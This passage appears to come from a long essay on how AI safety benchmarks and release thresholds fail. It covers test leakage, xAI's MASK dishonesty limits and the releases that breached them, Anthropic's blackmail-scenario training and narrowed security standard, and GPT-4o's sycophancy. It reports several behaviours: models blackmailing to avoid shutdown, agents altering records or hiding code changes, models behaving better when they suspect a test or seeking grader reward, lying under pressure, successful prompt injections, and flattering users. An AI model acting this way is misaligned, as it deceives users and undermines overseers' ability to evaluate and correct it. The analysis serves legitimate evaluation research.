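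R-Judge's headline score has a simpler flaw, which is that a model can beat more discerning ones by calling every record unsafe. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

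AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, did better. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' safety on AgentHarm and their resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. The two tests overlap, since both measure compliance with harmful requests, but the result suggests that AgentHarm measures more than knowledge. However, AgentHarm's standard score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable of the 18 models tested, had the safest score, which may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

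*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, and it found that greater capability came with almost no improvement in safety. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on the harm score, where higher is safer.

### Who maintains the tests?

Benchmarks also go out of date, and their developers often don't update them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Only one updated his regularly. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because updates take time and money and nobody rewards the work. One developer had posted his benchmark on a popular site and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any AI company used it.

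The developer who did make updates estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes because he expects new models to be trained on the prompts. Those who worked in industry said they evaluated their own products with red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only five participants, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media. A believable reason it offers for the neglect is that developers get credit for publishing a benchmark and very little for maintaining it.

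Newer tests don't necessarily solve the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models scored so close together that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. This was true of 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

### Three ways to earn a higher score

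Training can raise a safety score in three ways. Test prompts may leak into the training data, often by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where benchmarks are published. Developers may also write or generate new training examples that resemble the test. Or they may improve the underlying behaviour, in which case the model should also do better in situations that look nothing like the test.

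To tell these apart, a company can check whether a related measure that it did not train on also moves.

| What the training did | Original prompts | New prompts of the same kind | A different test of the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the test prompts | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Included similar scenarios | Better | Better | Little change |
| Improved the behaviour | Better | Better | Better |

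If the related measure is too close to the original, training on similar scenarios will look like a general improvement. A measure that is too different may miss a real improvement, since a model can learn to refuse fraud without learning anything about weapons. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement between safety tests, so before a company draws strong conclusions from a gap between two measures, it should check whether their scores used to rise and fall together.

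*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is an example of the comparison in the middle column. It replaces the AIR-Bench 2024 prompts with newly generated ones on the same risks. A single AI judge scored 14 models on both sets in English, from 0 for full compliance with harmful requests to 1 for refusing them all. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher.

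Leakage would produce large drops like those, but the new prompts may also be harder, because they are more realistic and some open with an appeal to authority. Llama 3 8B helps separate the two explanations. Meta released it in April 2024, before AIR-Bench 2024 came out, so it can't have been trained on the published prompts. Its score still fell from 0.70 to 0.61. If that drop of 0.09 is a fair estimate of the extra difficulty, about half of the drop for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 remains unexplained. One old model is a poor baseline, though, and the rest could come from training on similar prompts or from a weakness that only realistic requests expose.

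### Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, contains several pairs of related measures that moved in different directions. The table compares its results for the single-agent version with those for Grok 4 and with figures from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) for the version that reasons before answering. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Earlier model | Grok 4.20 |
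|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in chat | 0.07 (Grok 4.1) | 0.00 |
| Malicious tasks as an agent, AgentHarm | 0.14 (Grok 4.1) | 0.30 |
| Successful prompt injections, AgentDojo | 0.05 (Grok 4.1) | 0.33 |
| Answers changed after a user's wrong suggestion | 0.07 (Grok 4) | 0.04 |
| Different replies to users with opposite beliefs | 0.36 (Grok 4) | 0.35 |
| Users' delusions validated | 0.04 (Grok 4), 0.08 (Grok 4.1) | 0.02 |

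Grok 4.20 is almost perfect by the chat measure. But as an agent, it complied with malicious tasks twice as often, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads) succeeded more than six times as often.

xAI describes how it trained the model to refuse. It fine-tuned Grok on examples that reason about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and benign requests. But it does not explain why the two agent measures got worse. Some of the commentary is the same as in the Grok 4.1 card, including a statement that safety training is "able to greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system". That may be true compared with the same model before safety training, but it doesn't explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.33.

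One plausible explanation is that most of the refusal training looked like chat and did not carry over to agents. Another is that Grok 4.20 is a more capable agent. If xAI used AgentHarm's standard score, a model that completes more of each task would look less safe even if it refused just as often. A third is that Grok 4.20 became better at following instructions, including an attacker's. xAI gives this reason for a similar problem in its automated audit, a set of generated scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 0.20 for Grok 4.1 to 0.32 for Grok 4.20.

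The test conditions may also have changed. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt but doesn't state whether it did the same for Grok 4.20. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI also discovered that it had mistakenly run its chat refusal test only in English for earlier models, so the near-zero rates it published for Grok 4 covered one language instead of six.

Other results from the audit suggest that xAI improved more than its chat score. When no system prompt encouraged misuse, cooperation with misuse fell from 0.33 for Grok 4.1 to 0.14 in chat, and from 0.24 to 0.18 in agent scenarios. This measure of agents' behaviour improved even though the AgentHarm result got worse. xAI could resolve the discrepancy by running both models under identical conditions and reporting how often each refused separately from how much of the task it completed.

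The sycophancy results are also mixed. Scores improved on a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. They hardly changed on a test in which two users with opposite beliefs ask Grok the same question, such as whether aliens are real, and a grader checks whether the replies differ substantially. The multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.38 on this second test, slightly worse than Grok 4. Apparently the model learned to reject wrong answers that users suggest, but it still adjusts its opinions to its audience about as much as before.

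The fall in validated delusions is the best evidence of a real improvement. Correcting a person who has lost touch with reality is very different from answering a chemistry question, and xAI attributes the change to its training against sycophancy. But the card doesn't give the number of scenarios or a margin of error. If there were 100 scenarios per model, validated delusions would have fallen from eight with Grok 4.1 to two, which is encouraging but could be chance. Outsiders also don't know whether the training included conversations about delusions. If it did, the evaluation measured something the model was trained on.

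### Training on blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more direct comparison by describing what happened when Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its models. The researchers think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of the model acting as an agent. This makes the first explanation for Grok's results more believable.

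They first tried the obvious approach, training the model on scenarios similar to the tests. In each scenario, the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the training examples showed it declining to use that way. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misaligned actions on the tests |
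|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, while in the tests the model had to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests.

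The two approaches differed more on Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour and which the training did not imitate. Training on scenarios that resembled the blackmail evaluation reduced blackmail but did not reduce misalignment on the audit's held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

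Anthropic had already used the risky approach in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. It still shows that Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate poorly predicted its behavior elsewhere.

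Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Claude's Constitution more closely was an important step in making the advice data. Without it, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the tests, so unfamiliar training data is not enough by itself. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, and picking the best of many noisy scores probably made the top result slightly inflated. Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audit, and ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models.

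Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog taught two open models a written specification of how they should behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. A standard method based on examples with reasoning reduced them only to 48% and 14%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. The researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems that behave badly, or on documents about systems that behave well, to see how much its own behaviour would change. The bad examples made the model worse in situations close to the documents, but most of this effect disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their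 documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, and it isn't clear which differences matter.

Even a general improvement can leave other problems in place. After Anthropic made substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and reported agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

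### When the model recognises the test

Comparing results on measures used in training with results on held-out measures works only if the model behaves on both as it would in real use, but models can sometimes recognise a test. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test about 9% of the time, and xAI acknowledges that it could have recognised other tests without saying so. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its scores can improve on every evaluation, including the held-out ones, while its behaviour in real use stays the same.

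Reinforcement learning may encourage something similar by teaching a model to please its grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the developer's wishes will behave the same way as one that only tries to get a high grade. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded, then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

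They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. The checkpoints often did what the grader would reward when this conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and on several tasks this became more common as training went on. The result suggests that further reinforcement learning can make good evaluation results less informative, because a model that acts to satisfy graders should do well on any evaluation where it can guess what the grader rewards. The released o3 did have safety training, so the result does not show that it behaves this way.

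Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of telling the model what the grader preferred, because a capable model might treat such a statement as a test. In one of the examples they selected, a model did treat the statement as a test. It sided with the user, and its stated reason was that graders would reward it for doing so.

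## Numerical thresholds for releasing a model

A company can doubt an evaluation and still use it to decide whether to release a model. A release threshold makes that decision depend on a stated result, such as a harmful-answer rate below 5%. This turns a gradual measure into a yes-or-no decision. Lowering the rate from 5.1% to 4.9% changes the decision, but lowering it from 4.9% to 0.5% does not, even though the second reduction prevents 22 times as many harmful answers.

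If a model misses the threshold, the company can make it safer and test it again, but it also has easier options. It can adjust the model until the score falls just inside the limit, or release the model anyway and explain why the test matters less for this product. It can also redefine the measure so that fewer answers count as failures, or remove the number from its policy. Each of these can be reasonable, since tests contain mistakes and products differ, but each also lets a company release the model it would have released without a threshold.

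xAI is the best public example. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it published two numerical thresholds, released models on both sides of one of them, changed the test, and dropped both numbers.

### How MASK counts lies

One of the thresholds used MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that Richard Ren, first author on *Safetywashing*, and others released in 2025. It tests whether a model states what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. As xAI describes the procedure, the tester records the model's answer under pressure, asks about the same matter in a separate setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

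Suppose a model answering a journalist on behalf of a tobacco company denies that smoking causes cancer. The denial counts as a lie if the model consistently says in neutral conversations that smoking does cause cancer. Declining to comment would not be a lie, and a model that sincerely believed smoking was harmless would be wrong but honest. This test separates honesty from knowledge, which many safety benchmarks fail to do.

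xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. That definition has an odd consequence. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 90% of the questions and contradicts 60% of those beliefs. Its dishonesty rate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If further training makes its beliefs less consistent, so that it has them on only 70% of the questions, the rate falls to 42%. The model is just as willing to lie as before, but it now passes a limit of 50%.

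### An exception after six days

xAI (2025) set both limits in a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025. To be released, a model had to be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI developed the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

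The 50% limit is less generous than it sounds, because MASK deliberately puts the model under pressure. A score of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's ordinary answers are lies. Grok 4 scored 43%, and xAI dated its model card the same day as the framework, so the company probably knew that its best model already passed. A limit slightly above the current score can stop later models from getting much worse, but it doesn't require any improvement.

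Almost immediately after setting the 50% limit, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August. It released the model and did not mention the limit.

xAI gave two reasons for not being worried. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous abilities, and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The second reason sits awkwardly with another part of the same card, where xAI explained that it had run its general safety tests because people *could* use the model for general chat. It ran the test because of a possible use, then discounted the result because that use was unlikely.

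The argument has some merit, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed rarely asks a model to act as a tobacco company's spokesman. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and coding agents can lie in other ways, such as reporting that they ran a test when they didn't. xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, later built an evaluation for this problem. According to SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, the evaluation compares an agent's claims about its work with the final state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, where a higher score means fewer invented claims, and the best competitor tested scored 65%. A threshold on that test would have suited Grok Code Fast 1 much better than one on MASK. The company left the test out of its model card for Grok 4.6 a month later.

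xAI also suggested a cause for the high score. Its safety training had taught the model to answer every request that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited. Most requests to shade the truth are not crimes, so a model trained this way goes along with them, while a model that refused would not have lied. If xAI is right, training against false refusals pushed up the dishonesty rate, and a team responsible for only one of the two numbers could easily have missed the connection.

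The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, on the forum LessWrong, treats the release as a violation that xAI never directly acknowledged. It also questions whether a sensible account of how people might lose control of AI could leave out coding agents. This second criticism is strong because xAI had put the MASK limit in the loss-of-control part of its framework, and an agent that edits files and runs commands can do more damage by lying than a chatbot can.

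### Just inside the limit

The later results look much better, but xAI changed the test along the way.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK | 43% | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | MASK | 47% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | MASK | 63% | 50% |
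| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 49% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 46% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

Whether Grok 4 Fast passed depends on its settings. Users could turn off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster answers, but this raised its dishonesty rate from 47% to 63%. The framework did not specify which mode had to meet the threshold. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI called the difference interesting but did not compare either rate with the threshold.

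xAI had a cheap way to lower both scores. A few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The framework had stated that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive. The Grok 4 Fast card contradicts itself on this point: in one place xAI wrote that it had put an honesty instruction into use, and in another that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction of this kind. It recommended that developers who needed truthful answers add one themselves. The 47% was already inside the limit, so the threshold gave xAI no reason to make the change for everyone.

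Both modes of Grok 4.1 passed, one of them by one percentage point, or ten questions out of 1,000. If the questions are a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or less.

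There is no evidence that xAI tuned Grok 4.1 to score just under the limit. One such score can easily happen by chance, and the model scored further below the limit in its non-reasoning mode. But Grok 4.1 was more dishonest than Grok 4 in both modes, and the threshold permitted this because Grok 4 had scored seven points below it. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its rate of lying, presumably compared with the same model before that training, since the table in the same model card shows an increase over Grok 4.

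### One answer in twenty

The threshold for biology and chemistry is harder to track because xAI seldom reported a number that could be compared with it. The cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast give harmful-answer rates for a broad set of crimes but no separate rate for the restricted queries. The closest match is in the Grok 4.1 card, which reports tests of the filter that screens users' requests before the model sees them.

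| Requests | Missed by the filter | Missed when the request included a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The rate for direct requests is within the 5% limit, but the rate for disguised requests is far above it. The framework didn't specify which type of request the limit covers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is likely to disguise the request, so the rate for disguised requests better reflects the danger. However, the model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the share of disguised requests it answers could be much lower than 20%. xAI did not publish that share.

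xAI also didn't state how many requests it used. If there were 200 in biology, the filter missed six. A filter that really missed 5% would do at least that well about one time in eight.

Even a perfectly measured rate of 1 in 20 gives less protection than it seems to, because a person can ask again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one, and 45 would give a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will usually refuse a close variation, and a company can block an account that keeps trying. One answer is also far from enough to build a weapon. A threshold on determined users, such as the share of skilled testers who get a useful answer within a day, would measure the risk more directly but cost far more to test.

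xAI (2025) still had both limits in the next version of its framework, dated 30 December. It also repeated the plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but in four months it had added none.

### When is role-play a lie?

xAI first changed the test for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, using "a modified version of the MASK dataset" without explaining the modification. It reported a rate of 27% and called the model significantly more honest than Grok 4, for which it gave a rate of 43%. It had published the same figure for Grok 4 on the original test, so either it retested Grok 4 on the modified version and got the same result, or it compared scores from two different tests.

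xAI released the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, in which several copies of the model work together, without a MASK score. The company explained that MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each copy needs. This technical problem is believable, but the most recent framework still made a MASK score a condition of release.

For Grok 4.5, the company introduced MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing rather than asserting what it believes.

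The correction has a good basis in xAI's own definition of a lie as a knowingly false statement "intended to be received as true". If a user asks for a speech by a dishonest politician, the model writes falsehoods that nobody is supposed to believe, and a grader who compares the speech with the model's beliefs will find many contradictions. A test that counts such speeches as lies rewards models for refusing to write fiction, so training a model to do well on it would produce a worse writing assistant without making it more honest.

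Role-play is difficult to grade when the model knows it is playing a part and the other person doesn't. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the model to be Sam, a cheerful salesman who never admits that a heater is dangerous. A customer asks whether the heater is safe to leave on overnight. The model, aware that it is playing Sam, answers yes, and the customer has been told a lie that could lead to a fire. xAI's correction, as worded, depends on what the model is aware of, and it isn't clear how the grader treats a deceived audience. Giving a model a role is one of the most natural ways to pressure it, so a generous rule about role-play could exclude many of the lies under pressure that MASK is supposed to detect.

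The drop from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 could therefore come from the new grading, from training, or from both. For the grading alone to explain it, the new rules would have had to reclassify nearly 98% of the answers previously counted as lies. If the new grading changed little, Grok 4.5 would be about forty times less likely to lie. Both probably contributed, but the two published scores don't show how much. Scoring Grok 4.5 under both sets of rules, or Grok 4.20 under the new ones, would have separated the two effects. This would take little work, because the company could regrade answers it had already collected.

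Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are easier to compare, since both have scores on MASK-Rectified. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, nearly three times Grok 4.5's. The company revised this card five days after its original date and listed MASK among the corrected results. If MASK-Rectified still has about 1,000 questions, the number of lies rose from about 7 to 19, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Both rates are low, but a 1% threshold would have blocked Grok 4.6's release. The old limit of 50% would have been useless, since almost any model would pass it under the new grading.

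### A framework without the numbers

By then xAI had no published limit to apply. The xAI (2026) framework that took effect on 30 June contains neither the MASK threshold nor the one for biology and chemistry. It requires the company to make an overall judgement of whether each serious risk is acceptable, weighing tests, expert red-teaming and a safety margin, and taking into account how reliable the tests were.

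The new framework is better in some respects. It lists more kinds of evidence, including studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, and covers monitoring after release. It also allows for the unreliability of tests, which the old limits ignored. The basic refusal policy now covers requests about dual-use activity as well as crime. But outsiders could have shown that a result of 71.9% was over the old 50% limit, and they can't check an overall judgement that way.

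The company launched Grok 4.5 eight days after the framework took effect, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the model card, dated six days after the launch, SpaceXAI described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The release of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that the company had treated the test this way from the beginning.

In the model card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI wrote that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, but the June framework gives no scores for those thresholds. On one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. Human experts scored 22.1%, a figure xAI cited in 2025. There may be good reasons to consider 67.4% acceptable. Laboratory work takes more than answering questions, and xAI has pointed out that the human figure probably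 underestimates specialists working in their own field. But the model scored three times as high as the experts and was still below the threshold, so readers have reason to ask what the threshold is.

SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.7, which *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes as having the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Supporting this or any other claim about refusals requires both error rates, meaning how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

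### Thresholds that rest on judgement

xAI's June framework brought it closer to the rest of the industry, since most companies never tied a release to a benchmark score. They describe a dangerous ability in words and decide whether a model has it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, put a model in its "High" category for biology if it could give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. Before release, such a model needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and the company's leaders decided. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly. Unlike xAI with Grok Code Fast 1, OpenAI announced the possible exception and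 its conditions before it needed one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give people with modest resources substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack. When a model reached one of these levels, the company had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. An internal governance body had to approve the safety case before general release.

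Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave a lot of room for judgment. They also make these rules harder to satisfy by accident or by a trick, because a reviewer who suspects a test is flawed can ignore the score. For example, nobody could have satisfied OpenAI's rule by changing how a grader treats role-play. However, a company can change the protections it requires, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

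Anthropic's policy required a security standard to stop attackers from stealing the weights of models above a certain level of dangerous ability. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

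There is a decent argument for the narrower standard, since employees who need the weights for their work are extremely hard to stop from stealing them, and covering those employees may require controls that no AI company has yet. Anthropic also made the change in public. But it narrowed the standard a week before the release, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already met the broader one. Insiders are also a realistic way for a rival or a government to steal a model. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after finishing a round three days late, but that was a much smaller change, and the company gave a plausible safety reason for it.

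A different problem appeared in 2026, when Anthropic's models started to become too capable for the tests. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher there. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so it could no longer use them to rule the ability out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold had become more subjective.

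The survey was reasonable, because people who use a model every day notice failures that a test can't measure, and a saturated test is useless as a threshold at any number. But the respondents worked for the company, whose release of the model depended on their answers, and they had to forecast what better tools would make possible.

Outsiders can still check a qualitative judgement if the company gives them access. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. This kind of mistake is to be expected when people with a stake in the result make a subjective assessment. Readers could compare xAI's figures with its limit without special access.

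### Scores for twelve frameworks

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Their results give some idea of how common the gaps are. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The grades cover only what each company had written down.

The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an event that kills more than 100 people. Nuclear regulators and aircraft designers use such limits and derive the threshold for each component from the overall limit.

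xAI's first framework had half of this. It focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the December version adopted the definition in California's law, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither gave a probability beyond "non-trivial" or "foreseeable". Without one, there is no way to work out whether the right limit for restricted queries is 1 in 20, 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. The same is true of 1 in 2 on MASK. Both look like numbers that somebody chose because they were round and the current model could meet them.

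The probability of an AI-assisted attack with more than 100 victims is hard to estimate honestly, because nobody has good data on such attacks. A company that published an estimate might give a false impression of precision. It would still have to explain how its release thresholds follow from the estimate, and critics could then dispute particular steps of the argument.

Stelling and colleagues also noted that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions of their frameworks. The researchers' scores alone don't show whether a company lowered its standards or removed a promise it had found pointless.

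### Does changing a threshold show bad faith?

Critics often treat any weakening of a threshold as proof that the company never meant it. They argue that a threshold matters only when it is inconvenient, so a company that changes it at that moment keeps the reputation for having a limit without having to abide by it. There is a lot of truth in this, because it is easy to promise not to release a model that doesn't exist yet.

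But companies wrote these thresholds when they knew very little. If a company discovers that its test counts fiction as lying, it should fix the test, and if it learns that a required check is useless, it should stop spending money on it. If nobody could revise the rules, companies would have to keep the mistakes of 2023 and 2025, and they would have a reason to promise as little as possible.

Honest and opportunistic companies both revise thresholds, so a revision alone is weak evidence of opportunism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of honest companies and 90% of opportunistic ones revise a threshold within a year. An observer who initially considers the two kinds equally likely should put the chance of opportunism at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after seeing a revision. Now suppose a company weakens a limit just before it would have blocked a release and publishes no result under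 the old rule. If 5% of honest companies and 40% of opportunistic ones do that, the chance rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%.

The details of a change are therefore more informative than the fact that it happened. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is the most damaging item in xAI's record because the company exceeded its own limit by almost 22 points within a week, without revising the limit or mentioning the breach. An honest exception would have taken one more sentence, saying that the model had missed the threshold and why xAI was releasing it anyway. Carelessness could explain the omission as well as bad faith could. The people who wrote the card may not have treated the new framework as binding, which would be a different kind of problem.

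The role-play correction looks better. It fits the definition of lying that xAI was already using, and Grok 4.20's score of 27% suggests that the company didn't need the correction to get under 50%, although that score also came from a modified test. The missing comparison under the old grading is a serious fault, but the correction probably improves the test.

Removing the limits is harder to defend. A limit of 50% made no sense for MASK-Rectified, but that was a reason to choose a new number, and the role-play correction is irrelevant to the limit for restricted queries. xAI may have had a legal motive, because California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, and a precise number makes a violation easy to prove. A law meant to make companies keep their promises may have encouraged them to make vaguer ones. If xAI's lawyers had the limits removed as a sensible precaution,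 outsiders could infer little from the removal about how much the company cares about safety.

The timing and direction of the change to Anthropic's security standard suggest that the company made it for convenience, but the public notice is evidence against this. A company that wanted to hide a weaker standard could have kept the old wording and interpreted it loosely. Outsiders can criticise the change to the rule on insiders only because Anthropic wrote it down.

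## User approval scores and release decisions

A written limit, even a vague one, gives people something to point to when they want to stop a release. At release meetings, companies weigh many safety concerns that have no limit or number against product goals that have both. Companies usually measure product goals with A/B tests, in which some users get a new version of a model, others keep the old one, and analysts compare what the two groups do.

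Suppose a company gives an update to 100,000 users and keeps another 100,000 on the old version. The next day, 51% of the first group return, compared with 50% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. Two testers who have used the update for a week think it sounds insincere. At the release meeting, they can't say how often this happens, how many users it will hurt or what would count as fixing it. In the multitask model, people shift their effort towards measured tasks, and discussion at a meeting can shift towards measured results in the same way.

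The A/B test's confidence interval describes only how precisely the company measured return visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the updates that reach this stage have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers object to 60% of those and to 15% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 31%. If users like flattering updates as much as sound ones, a successful A/B test leaves that chance at 31%, however many users took part. The company should then delay the update if releasing a bad one would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

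On the same numbers, about 69% of the testers' objections would be false alarms. That may be why managers overrule testers, since a manager who had heard a dozen false alarms would be inclined to ignore the next objection.

### How GPT-4o became more flattering

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The model began to praise users extravagantly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

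OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

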